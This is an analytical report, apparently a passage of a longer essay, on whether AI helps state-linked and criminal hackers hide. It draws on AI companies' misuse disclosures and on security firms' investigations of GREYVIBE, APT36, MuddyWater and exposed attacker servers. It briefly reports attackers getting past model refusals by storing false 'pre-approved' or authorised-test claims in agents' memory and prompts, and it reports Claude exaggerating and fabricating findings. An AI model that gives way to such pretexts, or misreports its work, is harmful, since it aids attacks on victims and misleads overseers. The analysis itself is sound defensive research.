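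The rebuilding was a way to evade detection. It would also help operational security if the new versions stopped sharing code, but Anthropic does not say whether they did. The agents that registered domains, configured phishing servers and placed malware on disposable machines were a clearer benefit. The APT28 server in Arizona lacked such separation. However, Midnight Blizzard already had a reputation for care, so if the attribution is right, the case shows a strong group improving and is not evidence about whether a weak one can catch up. The AI assistance also did not keep the group hidden. Anthropic learned its tools, many of its targets and one operator's nickname, JackPoterz, and Microsoft had described part of the campaign in July 2026.

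The operators of GTG-10007 seem to have been much less experienced. They spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One had been an intern at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Yet the group targeted about fifty organisations, ran thirteen agents that collected material on a schedule, and had one workflow that found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. Anthropic calls this espionage and says the collection matched the interests of the Chinese state. It does not say the state gave the orders, so the group's link to the state is weaker than that of GTG-20006.

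If the undergraduates did most of this themselves, that is strong evidence that AI raises the skill floor. It is also evidence that AI has not closed the operational security gap, because Anthropic, whose service they used, could tell where they studied and which employers they were talking to. Anthropic does not explain how it found out, but one guess is that the students used the same account for hacking, coursework and job applications.

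GTG-50014 is a criminal group with no known link to a state. It consists of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another, a French speaker who called himself frkoo, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords that developers had left inside.

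Anthropic calls the affiliates' operational security "mixed". While harvesting other people's secrets, frkoo exposed the address of one of his own servers, the login details of a proxy and several tokens that controlled his Telegram bots. One would expect such mistakes if AI raises output without changing the error rate. But nobody has counted his errors per operation, so the group may also have become somewhat more or less careful.

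### False identities

North Korean IT workers depend on AI for concealment more than any of these hackers do. They take remote jobs at foreign companies under invented names, and their wages go to the regime. The regime used to train such workers for years, but in August 2025 Anthropic reported on some who apparently could not write code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. They used it to invent careers, pass technical interviews and do the work.

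A false identity as a senior engineer is harder to maintain than a false name on a domain registration, because the worker has to answer colleagues' questions every day. Here the model supplied the knowledge that made the identity believable. This is the best example in the disclosures of AI removing a weakness in operational security that came from missing skills. However, a worker who loses access to the model may be unable to maintain the identity.

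OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes similar job applications. OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, and said only that their behaviour was consistent with North Korean schemes. So the users' concealment partly worked, although OpenAI recognised the pattern and banned the accounts.

Influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them, show a similar mixture. Anthropic lists increased operational security as a trend among them. Users asked Claude to remove the marks of machine-written text, deleted codenames and hidden file data before delivering their work, and reached Claude through foreign phone numbers and rotating accounts. One man in Bangladesh went through 29 accounts. (He also named his program "fake_news_3.py".)

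Users were often much less careful in the conversations themselves. Three Iranian propaganda operations disguised their location when they signed up, but then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their job was. An operation that Anthropic attributes with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates gave Claude a file of standing instructions that named the senior officials who were to receive the results.

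OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and it became known because the user asked for help editing the status report.

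OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users who told ChatGPT to write social media comments that hid any sign they were Russian. The instruction did not cover the website that the comments advertised, which called Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. The comments led OpenAI to the website and the rest of the operation.

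In all these cases, the users hid from the public but talked freely to the model. They must have known they needed to hide, since they often asked the model for help with it. Poor discipline is a better explanation, or perhaps they didn't consider that the AI company might be monitoring their conversations.

### Which requests bear on operational security

The requests fall into five groups.

| Request | Example | Effect on operational security |
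|---|---|---|
| Translation and natural-sounding text | Russian users who wanted no trace of Russian | Removes clues to nationality |
| Personas | North Korean IT workers | Hides who is acting |
| Disguising code | An Iranian user who had Claude build a program that renames and pads malware | Mostly detection evasion; also hides origin if it removes traits that link tools to a group |
| Infrastructure | APT27's relay network; GTG-20006's disposable servers | Hides where attacks come from and limits what one server reveals |
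| Advice on staying hidden | Chinese users planning how to keep fake accounts separate | Direct, but reveals the plan to the AI company |

Disguising code is among the most common requests in the 832 accounts, but it is the least related to operational security. Nobody has published comparable counts for the other kinds of request. Translation may matter most for weaker groups, because it takes little effort and no planning, and clumsy language has often exposed groups. Translation would not have helped UglyGorilla, who used one nickname for years, or the GRU officers who registered their cars at their unit's address.

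AI could save the most labour on infrastructure, but it can also let a group repeat the same mistake on a larger scale. LKM Company, a French advertising agency that Anthropic could not tie to any government, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. It ran them all on shared hosting from a single account, so investigators who found one site could link it to the rest.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who probably worked for a Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They had ChatGPT edit reports on how to create backup accounts and keep Facebook from detecting that their accounts were connected. The advice may have been sound, but editing the reports with ChatGPT gave OpenAI a copy of it.

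### How far to trust the disclosures

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that those in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. A reader who treated them as representative would overestimate how capable AI makes the average hacker. The selection could bias estimates of operational security in either direction, because companies are more likely to publish cases of spectacular blunders or unusually clever disguises than cases of users who hid moderately well and achieved little.

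The companies' reports also don't compare these groups with the same groups working without AI. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by asking how much faster, wider or deeper an operation became, but its investigators see only the version that used Claude. A group like Midnight Blizzard would have had disposable servers even without AI. The case for uplift is stronger for the North Korean workers, because they seemed unable to do the job at all without help.

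The companies have commercial interests in these stories. A report that a model ran most of a spying campaign is both a warning and an advertisement for the model, and Anthropic argues in the same document that defenders need Claude for the abilities the attackers used. OpenAI's June report concerned campaigns against American data centres and against OpenAI itself. However, disclosing that spies used a product for months reflects badly on the company, as do some of the details. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software, and that during GTG-1002 Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. These admissions make the accounts more believable, but the cases the companies chose to publish may still be unrepresentative.

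Disclosures can increase without any increase in misuse, because the companies have hired investigators, improved their classifiers and started to exchange tips, all of which help them find more cases. They also have only a partial view, or none, of users who rely on stolen accounts, unauthorised resellers or open-weight models.

Security researchers criticised the GTG-1002 report when it appeared because it contained no technical indicators, meaning the server addresses, domains and file fingerprints that let other companies search their own records for the same attacker. Without them, outsiders could not confirm the campaign, connect it to a known group or test the claim that a state was behind it. The September 2026 report gives indicators for most of its hacking cases, including GTG-20006, whose malware it names. Other investigators can now look for those tools and servers and compare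 them with Microsoft's findings. They still cannot check Anthropic's account of what the users typed, which is the source of most of the evidence about operational security.

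## Investigations of state-linked groups that use AI

Outside investigators work from what a group leaves on victims' machines, on its own servers and in public malware collections. They see many of the group's mistakes directly, but they cannot read its conversations with a model, so they usually have to infer the use of AI from traces in the code.

In 2026, security companies found traces of AI use in the work of three groups: GREYVIBE, which serves Russian interests, APT36, from Pakistan, and MuddyWater, from Iran. All three also repeatedly exposed their own activity.

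### How investigators recognise AI-written code

Emoji are the most conspicuous sign of AI use. Malware often sends its operators short status messages, and in one MuddyWater program these contained check mark and cross emoji. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the group Boggy Serpens. Unit 42's *Boggy Serpens Threat Assessment* explains that malware authors usually prefer plain characters, which any system can display and which don't make their code easy to recognise. Language models often add emoji by default when asked for a command-line tool or a Telegram bot.

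Models also tend to explain each step in comments and leave placeholders for the user to fill in. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a script that the security company Huntress recovered from an intrusion in June 2026. The attacker had no known tie to a state. The script contained a placeholder server name, several fallback methods and colourful output. Its title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which suggests that somebody had repeatedly asked a model to fix it.

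How much such signs prove depends on how common AI-written malware is. Suppose that 20% of AI-written malware contains emoji, compared with 1% of human-written malware. If AI writes half of all new malware, a program with emoji has a 95% chance of being AI-written. If AI writes only 5%, the chance drops to 51%. Four emoji in one program are only slightly better evidence than one, because an author who uses one will probably use more. Metadata from an AI code editor is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on the programmer's taste.

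A group can delete all of these signs before it uses the code, so investigators mostly recognise AI use by groups that left them in.

### GREYVIBE's mistakes

*GREYVIBE* (Hassan Nejad, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a weaker group using AI. WithSecure, where Hassan Nejad works, began investigating the group in January 2026 and published its findings in May. The group had been attacking Ukrainian targets since at least August 2025. It sent phishing emails in the name of Ukrainian authorities and built websites for a fake adult club. Many of the club's victims were in Kharkiv, and some were soldiers. On later versions of the site, victims whose devices the group had already infected could make video calls to a "model", and these calls sent video and audio of the victims to the attackers.

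WithSecure has high confidence that the operators speak Russian, work on Moscow time and serve Russian state interests. It does not know how they are connected to the state. They could be criminals whom an intelligence service hired or absorbed, or a mixed team. WithSecure has moderate confidence that the operators have criminal ties, partly because criminals use a simpler version of the group's main malware.

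The evidence of AI use is strong overall but varies across the group's tools. Hassan Nejad found signs that the group used ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Ideogram. He has high confidence that a model rewrote the group's main malware, PhantomRelay, in early 2026, but only low confidence that a model helped write the original. WithSecure's press release nevertheless lists both versions as developed with AI. He has moderate to high confidence that a model helped write LegionRelay, a later program that lets operators control a victim's computer, and the longer scripts that operators ran on computers they had already infected.

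In Google's CANFAIL case, hackers left a model's explanatory comments in their malware. The case overlaps significantly with GREYVIBE's phishing. The two reports probably describe the same group, so they should count as one example of a careless group using AI.

The group made its first large mistake before its first known attack. From June 2025 its developers uploaded hundreds of unfinished programs to VirusTotal, a website that checks files against many antivirus products, probably to see whether the products would recognise them. These tests helped the group evade detection, but VirusTotal also shares files with security researchers, so investigators gained a record of the group's development work. SandCat had made a similar mistake years earlier by running Kaspersky's antivirus on its development machines.

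Some of the files contained identifying details. A developer left a working folder in a set of shortcuts, which revealed the username "dimak" on a computer called "paranoidandroid". Another file, a program disguised as a PDF, mistakenly had the icon of a video codec package. The fake adult-club campaign used the same unusual icon, which linked the two campaigns.

The worst exposure came from LegionRelay, a program the group introduced to the adult-club campaign in December 2025, probably to separate that campaign from its phishing. This should have improved the group's operational security, but flaws in the program's design exposed parts of the control system behind it, and WithSecure watched the operators for months. It analysed thousands of their commands and could see when they worked and which files they wanted. The control server also published documentation of its functions, including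 one for keeping a dossier on each victim.

The table sorts the group's errors by whether AI prevented them, had no effect on them or helped cause them. The labels are judgements based on Hassan Nejad's findings.

| Error | Effect of AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing code that links the group to older operations | Possibly prevented | WithSecure found no definitive link to a known group, but the group may be new |
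| Uploading test files to VirusTotal | Left alone | The developers chose to use a public service |
| Leaving a username in shortcuts | Left alone | A developer forgot to change the working folder |
| Using Moscow time and Russian comments | Mostly left alone | People configured the machines, though a model may have written some comments |
| Using the same icon in two campaigns | Left alone | Somebody apparently attached the wrong icon |
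| Leaving a test archive on live websites | Left alone | Nobody removed it |
| Publishing the control server's documentation | Probably helped cause | Some web frameworks publish such pages by default, and a model probably helped write the server |
| Building LegionRelay with exposed functions | Probably helped cause | A model probably helped write the program |
| Leaving folders open on the adult-club websites | Possibly helped cause | A model probably helped build the sites, but other groups made this error without known AI use |
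| Leaving comments that record the operators' requests | Caused | A model very likely wrote the comments, and nobody deleted them |

Of the ten errors, AI may have prevented one, had no effect on five, and contributed or may have contributed to four. The clearest new type of error is leaving explanatory comments in the code. One comment recorded that the operator had asked for a particular technique for hiding a program window, and another explained how the malware would distract the victim while it installed itself. Investigators normally have to infer such intentions from the code itself.

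The case for blaming AI is weaker for LegionRelay. Hassan Nejad cites the program's design flaws as one reason to think a model helped write it, so it is partly circular to then blame the model for those flaws. He also cites the style of the names in the code, which is separate evidence of AI use, but human programmers build insecure control servers too, so the model may not have caused the flaws. A fair test would compare LegionRelay with something the same developers wrote without AI.

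### What GREYVIBE hid successfully

GREYVIBE has no known history before 2025, so its later work can only be compared with its own early work. It became more careful in some respects. Before its first attacks, it moved its PhantomRelay servers away from the hosting company that most criminal users of the malware preferred. It registered new domains, whereas most of the criminal operations used hijacked ones. In March 2026, it began fetching the address of its LegionRelay server from a Telegram channel, which made the infrastructure harder to track.

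These changes were mostly decisions about infrastructure, and Hassan Nejad does not show that a model suggested them, though he finds signs that AI helped configure the servers behind the malware. There is better evidence that AI helped rewrite PhantomRelay, but he considers the rewriting largely cosmetic and thinks it was meant to evade existing detection rules. WithSecure still recognised the malware.

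The best evidence for improved operational security is that WithSecure could not connect GREYVIBE to any earlier group. Hassan Nejad suggests that the group may be using AI to replace its old tools and avoid being linked to its past activity. If so, AI has done work that once required a team of developers, and an experienced group could pass for a new one.

But a group that really is new would also have no history to find. The only promising lead to earlier activity was a tool that GREYVIBE used briefly in its tests, which produced disk-image files much like those that criminals around the TrickBot malware used in 2021 and 2022. If the developers did inherit this tool, AI could not hide the connection while they kept using it.

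WithSecure announced its research with the words "AI is closing the capability gap". This is plausible for the minimum skill needed to run attacks, since a group that WithSecure considers low to moderately sophisticated ran several campaigns at once with its own malware. But the claim does not extend to operational security, because WithSecure said in the same announcement that flaws in the AI-built malware gave researchers months of visibility.

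### APT36 and "vibeware"

APT36, also called Transparent Tribe, mainly targets the Indian government and its embassies. *APT36*, a report by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues for the security company Bitdefender, places the group in Pakistan. It attributes the campaign it covers to the group with medium confidence. The targets fit Pakistani state interests, but the report does not name an agency that directs the group.

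Bitdefender calls the evidence of AI use conclusive. Project files contained metadata from AI code editors, and the finished programs contained emoji. The group was also producing a new malware variant every day, often in little-used programming languages such as Nim, Zig and Crystal. Bitdefender calls this sort of malware "vibeware", after "vibe coding", the practice of letting a model write software with little human checking.

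The malware was poorly made. One program stole passwords from web browsers but had a placeholder instead of its server's address, so it could not send them anywhere. Another always reported that an infected computer was online, because checking the computer's status also reset the time of last contact.

Neither bug exposed the group. The password stealer revealed less than a working version would have, because it contained no server address for investigators to find. Bad code and bad operational security often occur together, but malware can fail to work without revealing who made it.

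Bitdefender argues that the volume of malware could still wear out defenders, and calls the strategy "Distributed Denial of Detection". Many security products recognise malware by comparing it with known code or with patterns typical of common programming languages. Malware written in a rare language may match neither. Writing it used to require a programmer who knew the language, but a model can translate an existing program. APT36 also put several programs on most victims' computers, each with its own communication channel, so that removing one did not end the intrusion.

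Suppose there are four programs on a computer and defenders have an 80% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, compared with 20% for a single program. However, the chance that defenders find at least one also rises, from 80% to 99.8%. Installing several programs therefore works against an overstretched team that deletes whatever its software flags and moves on, but works badly against a team that examines the whole computer after the first alarm.

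Bitdefender considers the strategy misguided because modern security products monitor a program's behavior, which does not change when the program is written in a rare language. Bitdefender sells such products, so it benefits from this conclusion. Huntress's script supports the concern at least for older methods, because signature-based antivirus has nothing to match when an attacker uses a program only once.

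The volume did little for APT36's operational security. The username "Nightmare" linked several of its systems, much as the nickname "UglyGorilla" had linked APT1's operations. Other names may have been false clues. Bitdefender thinks the username "kumar", found in some programs, was probably meant to suggest an Indian developer. If so, the group knew that investigators look at usernames, so ignorance does not explain why it reused "Nightmare".

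Translating a program into another language also preserved its design. The Zig version of one tool had nearly the same commands and messages as the Crystal version, which made the connection between the two obvious.

APT36 used to rely on ready-made attack software, such as Cobalt Strike and the open-source Havoc. Bitdefender calls the move to vibeware "a technical regression", since the older tools worked better. The group evidently had doubts too, because it kept the older tools as a backup. One of them, a loader Bitdefender knew from earlier campaigns, was important evidence for attributing the new campaign to APT36.

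The group became more careful in at least one respect. It controlled much of its malware through ordinary services such as Discord, Slack and Google Sheets, which need passwords or access tokens. In December 2025 it stored the tokens for one tool inside the program itself. It then moved them to an online database that anyone could read, and by January 2026 to one that required authentication. A model may have helped the group address this weakness so quickly. Bitdefender could still describe commands that operators had sent through Discord and Slack since 8 December, including their frequent typing errors.

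### MuddyWater's readable control channel

Of the three groups, MuddyWater has the best-established link to a state, because both U.S. Cyber Command and MITRE say it belongs to Iran's intelligence ministry. The security company Group-IB has high confidence that MuddyWater is behind a campaign that began in January 2026, mainly against targets in the Middle East and North Africa.

The code alone is weaker evidence of AI use here than in the other two cases. Group-IB found four emoji in the messages of one new backdoor, a program that gives attackers continuing access to a computer. Unit 42 examined the same backdoor and called the emoji a strong indication of AI. Google separately found that MuddyWater had used Gemini to develop malware, which makes AI use in the backdoor much more likely. An obscene joke in the program's October 2025 instructions suggests that a person wrote part of its text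 without a model.

The backdoor received its commands through a bot on the messaging service Telegram, so the group didn't need its own server and its traffic could blend in with that of ordinary Telegram users. But the program had to contain the bot's credential, which anyone who took the program apart could find. Group-IB recovered operators' commands from October 2025 and from the campaign in early 2026.

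The commands also revealed details about the attackers. On 28 January, someone apparently tested the backdoor on the computer where he had built it, and the test recorded the username "Jacob" and the folder he was working in. The same username appeared in an older MuddyWater program. A second username in the logs, "DontAsk", was also listed as the author of the documents that the group sent to victims. It isn't known whether a model designed the control channel, but a person chose to run the test through the same bot that the group then used in its attacks.

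Group-IB also found an open directory on one of the campaign's servers and obtained the server's source code and a history of the commands used to set it up. At one point the operator had typed a program's name with the keyboard still set to Persian. MuddyWater had left directories open before, and some of the tools in this one had also appeared in those.

Other parts of the operation were more careful. The group put its servers behind a commercial relay service, set up a decoy website that was probably made with AI, and used some servers for only a few days. One program shut down if it detected that it was on a network belonging to a honeypot, a decoy system that researchers use to study attackers. Group-IB still found the servers' real addresses.

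In March, Ctrl-Alt-Intel's *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026) described more of the group's infrastructure. According to Securitricks' *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026), a summary of that report, operational security failures made the research possible and revealed several control programs the group had built itself. The summary does not mention AI. Two of the server addresses it lists also appear in Group-IB's report, so the two investigations partly cover the same exposure.

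MuddyWater has become more capable. Unit 42 says that the group favoured speed over stealth in its early campaigns, but has put more effort into staying inside networks unnoticed in recent ones. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI, because Unit 42 also thinks the group has probably received more resources and help from other Iranian units. The group did not need AI for one of its best disguises, which was to send malicious documents from a hijacked mailbox at Oman's foreign ministry.

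Operational security did not improve to the same extent. Unit 42 connected two of the group's malware families because they shared a decryption key and a file path. Versions of one family also contained different developers' usernames, which Unit 42 could match to targets in Israel and Azerbaijan. Palo Alto Networks' *Unmasking Boggy Serpens' AI-Powered Surge* argues that the group generates new code for each wave of attacks so that it looks different every time. This may evade scanners that look for exact matches, but the company's researchers found enough repetition to link the waves.

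### Later cases and missing ones

Later in 2026, the clearest improvement in concealment came from a stronger group, GTG-20006, whose AI agents rebuilt malware and set up disposable servers. But the security company ReversingLabs says it had identified and classified the malware weeks before Anthropic published its report. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a trick that might delay an analyst but does not hide who the attackers are.

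If AI helped a group avoid detection entirely, that group would be missing from these investigations, just as well-hidden groups are missing from the older record. Suppose twenty less skilled groups adopt AI and twelve become so careful that nobody notices them again. Investigators would study the remaining eight and find serious errors in every one. They would also find errors in every group they studied if AI had helped none of the twenty. In the first case, twelve groups would have gone quiet, but groups also go quiet for other reasons, such as losing their funding.

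GREYVIBE, APT36 and MuddyWater therefore show that a group can use AI extensively and still be careless, but not how often that happens. Investigators may also have reported on other groups without recognizing their AI use. If a group deleted the emoji and comments from its code, for example, a report could describe it as having improved without AI.

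## Exposed servers of AI-driven attackers

In 2026 researchers repeatedly found servers where attackers had left their working files open to the internet, including the records of their AI agents. Investigators could often read what the operators had asked for and what the agents had done, whereas with GREYVIBE and APT36 they had to infer AI use mostly from the code.

Most of these attackers seem to be criminals, and few have a demonstrated tie to a state. They are still a useful comparison because a less skilled state-linked group that adopted AI would probably use the same commercial models and open-source agent software. Several of the attackers also attacked ministries and other government bodies.

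Criminals and state hackers have different reasons for hiding, and it is hard to say which way this skews the comparison. A criminal risks prison, while an intelligence officer who stays in their own country risks little. But the officer has superiors who can impose rules, and a criminal may only need to stay hidden until the money arrives.

### UAT-10147

In August 2026, Cisco's threat research team, Talos, published *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations*, which describes a cybercrime group that hacked web servers to steal data and manipulate search results. Talos has moderate to high confidence that the group belongs to a new class of attackers who use AI agents to make money.

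Talos noticed a hacked machine communicating with one of UAT-10147's download servers, looked up the server and found an open directory. Such a server has to be reachable from the internet so that victims' machines can fetch malware from it, which may be why leaving a directory open is such a common mistake. UAT-10147 also kept its target lists, tools and logs on the server, where a careful group would keep only the malware.

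*Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) examined 6,360 files from the server, with some help from language models, and found strong signs that AI had helped create 209 of them. The evidence for the rest was mixed or inconclusive, so 209 is closer to a minimum than a full count. The files covered 656,857 targets, of which the group had marked 20,427 as especially interesting.

Few of the attacks demonstrably worked. ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* summarizes the results that Talos confirmed from the logs:

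| Software attacked | Confirmed result |
|---|---|
| CyberPanel, a program for managing web hosting | Ran commands on 24 of 13,028 servers |
| PHP on Windows web servers | Ran code on 18 servers |
| cPanel, another hosting program | Got past the login on 19 servers, and confirmed control of six of them again |

All three flaws were publicly known and had patches. If no server appears twice, the total is 61 servers, or about one for every 10,800 targets. Most of the listed systems may never have had any of these flaws, so the low rate doesn't prove that the AI-written tools were bad. Another operator did better with a similar approach. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an exposed server from which someone using Claude Code had scanned millions of targets and confirmed more than 900 successful exploits.

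Two of the AI-written files on UAT-10147's server revealed unnecessary details about a victim and an operator. One was a guide to exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's web software. Most of it was general, but the ninth section recorded a real intrusion, including the victim's server names, internal addresses and secret keys. The other was a script containing a file path from an operator's own computer, which revealed the username "dajiba", a vulgar Chinese word. The group understood how useful such details are. When it attacked a Vietnamese government server, it downloaded two files that leaked usernames and used those names to guess passwords.

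UAT-10147 was technically capable. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 deploys Spectre, a cross-platform implant with Linux rootkit and BYOVD capabilities* credits the group with "operational maturity" for its custom malware and its ability to disable security software. The group had also installed an AI tool that searches source code for flaws. Cisco Talos thinks it plausible that the group used this tool to check its own systems too, but even if it did, the folder stayed open.

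### Sixty-six operations from one server

VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a single operator who ran 66 operations between 24 September and 14 October 2026. The targets included Vietnam's defence ministry, Taiwan's parliament and Indonesia's State Intelligence Agency, as well as airlines, payment companies and a group of bicycle brands. The operator used Cairn, an open-source framework that divides a task among many AI agents.

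According to VULONE, 48 of the 66 operations (73%) gained some access. Six reached full control of a system, 39 could run commands with lesser rights, and three only planted a web shell, a small program that accepts commands through a website. The 73% is far above UAT-10147's rate, but the two figures measure different things because VULONE counted operations against whole organisations. Each operation probably tried several systems and needed to breach only one.

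On 29 September someone started a simple web server that made the machine's folder for temporary files public. It stayed up until 15 October and received more than 753,000 requests from 19,307 internet addresses. While VULONE was copying the operator's databases, at least one other party was downloading them too. The files contained working passwords for victims' systems, so the operator's carelessness put the victims at risk again.

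VULONE concluded that the operator was Chinese-speaking, linked to China and motivated by money. It found no evidence of state sponsorship in the files it examined, despite the list of ministries.

This is one small firm's account, and the figures of 66 and 48 depend on how it read the operator's records. The introduction says the operations took sixteen days, but the dates given later span about three weeks. The folder was open for sixteen days, so VULONE may have confused the two periods.

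The scale is believable, however. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports that the security company NorForge found more than 20 open Cairn control panels that were probably malicious. Fourteen seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking actor and listed over 1,100 attack projects, mostly against online shops and payment systems.

### CyberXero and the ransomware affiliates

CyberXero is a Russian-speaking initial access broker, someone who breaks into networks and sells the access to other criminals. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the security company SOCRadar. CyberXero ran 51 specialized agents through Claude Code. One automated run scanned 4,708 targets and got into the administration panels of 429 websites. In a separate, more manual campaign, CyberXero attacked Ukrainian energy companies,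 including a heating provider in Kharkiv. SOCRadar considers the broker financially motivated, although a Russian intelligence service might well choose such targets.

CyberXero divided its work among eight machines, with separate ones for scanning, delivering malware and making money from the results. But the open directory was on the workstation that ran its agents, and it contained AI session logs, agent configurations, access tokens and stolen data. An agent that manages several servers needs their addresses and passwords, so its files can link servers that the operator tried to keep separate. AI may therefore make separate servers easier to run but also allow a single mistake on the agent's machine to expose them all.

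Affiliates of two ransomware gangs, INC and The Gentlemen, also left servers exposed. Affiliates carry out the break-ins and use the gang's software to extort the victims. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that SOCRadar found seven exposed servers. The 8,257 messages came from 133 AI sessions. The affiliates also used AI-managed knowledge bases to track victims, stolen passwords and the progress of each campaign.

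In these affiliates' intrusions, a person wrote the instructions for each victim and reviewed every step the agent took, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). The records were still exposed, presumably because the reviewer was thinking about the victim's network and not about where the logs were being stored.

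### Exposed operators who look more like spies

The targets in a few other cases fit espionage better, although the ties to a state are weak. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, a report by Hunt.io, traces an attack to a server in Hong Kong that exposed three directories over three days in July 2026. The server had once hosted a controller for ShadowPad, malware that several Chinese state-linked groups have used, but an earlier tenant of the server may have installed the controller.

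Another Hunt.io report, *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, covers an operator who attacked Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party. The worst break-in was at the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing. That seems an unlikely target for someone working for the Chinese government, although the other two would fit. Hunt.io connected five exposed workspaces to this operator, partly because the same accounts appeared in several of them.

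### Why an agent writes things down

A careful human operator can keep a plan and a few server names in their head, but a language model retains nothing from one session to the next unless the software saves it and supplies it again. If one agent finds a password on Monday and another needs it on Tuesday, the software must have stored the password, the machine it opens and how the first agent got it. Cairn stores this information on a shared board for each project, where agents post every fact they discover for all the project's other agents to read.

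The operation depends on these records, so an operator who deletes them too early also deletes the agents' stored information about the campaign. Human groups have a milder version of this problem. ITG18, for example, filmed its work to train colleagues, but a person had to decide to make those videos, while agent software saves its sessions by default.

The table lists the main kinds of trace.

| Trace | Why it exists | Example of what it revealed |
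|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | To resume or review a session | The ransomware affiliates' 8,257 messages |
| Agent memory | To carry facts from one session to the next | A Russian-speaking fraudster's username and where the stolen passwords were |
| Stored instructions and permissions | To avoid repeating preferences and approving each command | A French-speaking hacker's language, methods and plans |
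| Task databases | To divide work among agents | The targets and results of the 66 operations |
| AI account and billing records | To log in and pay | Six subscription accounts used by VULONE's operator |

The examples in the second and third rows come from an August 2026 Cisco Talos study of AI records that hackers had accidentally exposed. The fraudster had written into the agent's memory that all targets were "pre-approved", so every new session would start from that claim. The claim helped get past the model's refusals, but it also left a written record of the fraudster's intent.

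In the French-speaking hacker's case, Talos recovered no conversations, but it learned from the standing instructions that the user spoke French by voice input and that the tools could steal source code from 13 services. A separate file listed 121 types of command that the agent could run without asking. Deleting every transcript would not have removed these files.

CloudSEK's *AI agent driven offensive operation crypto wallet credential compromise* shows that transcripts are especially damaging to attackers because they separate the instructions a person typed from the work the agent did. Investigators rarely get such evidence of intent from malware. The prompts included a reusable Chinese text claiming that the attacks were authorised tests.

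Some attackers left these records on the victim's machine. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes a hacked server where OpenAnalysis researchers found complete installations of two coding agents, with prompts and session logs. The attackers had run the agents on that server, so the researchers could recover the records without an open directory.

Account records may be the most useful evidence for identifying an attacker. Coding agents can store access tokens and account identifiers on the computer where they run, according to SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026). VULONE considers the billing and identity records behind its operator's AI accounts the best way to identify the operator. The operator had six subscriptions and another 16 identities on a coding service, each of which gives investigators another record to follow. The extra identities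 were apparently a way to avoid paying for some of the estimated 36.7 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process).

But this route sometimes fails. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* points out that payments for resold accounts can be traced only as far as the middleman, and the AI company has no usable identity to pursue.

### How much the open directories prove

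Like the cases of GREYVIBE, APT36 and MuddyWater, these cannot be used to estimate how often AI users are careless. The selection bias is even stronger here because investigators found most of these operators through files they had left open, so the sample is missing anyone who ran the same agents behind a password.

Snorre's search gives a rough idea of how much the exposed servers leave out. Most of the AI attack tools it found on the internet required a login, so open panels were a minority even among the systems a scan could detect. Some of the tools belonged to legitimate security testers, and nobody knows how many attackers kept theirs off the public internet altogether.

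Snorre saw no obvious state activity on the open panels and assumes that state actors know how to secure a dashboard. Operation Talked, a 14-month espionage campaign against Ukrainian defence companies, gives some reason to doubt that assumption. SOCRadar attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Russia-linked actor, which left 8,436 files in an open directory. SOCRadar's summary doesn't mention AI, however.

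The same ambiguity affects comparisons among criminals. BushidoToken (2026), in *Top Ransomware Gangs &amp; AI Pentesting Tools*, observes that smaller ransomware crews are trying AI attack frameworks while leading affiliates of gangs such as Akira and Qilin are conspicuously absent. One of the smaller crews, WhiteArmor, ran its framework on the same rented server that it had used for its public website. The leading affiliates may have decided they don't need these tools, or they may be using them without leaving them exposed, and an outsider would see the same thing in either case.

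Legitimate users leave AI software exposed too. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that exposed AI infrastructure grew by 63% in nine months, according to the internet-scanning company Censys. Much of this growth probably reflects how many people are installing AI software. Attackers who adopt AI software have another set of services to secure, and many ordinary companies evidently struggle with that as well.

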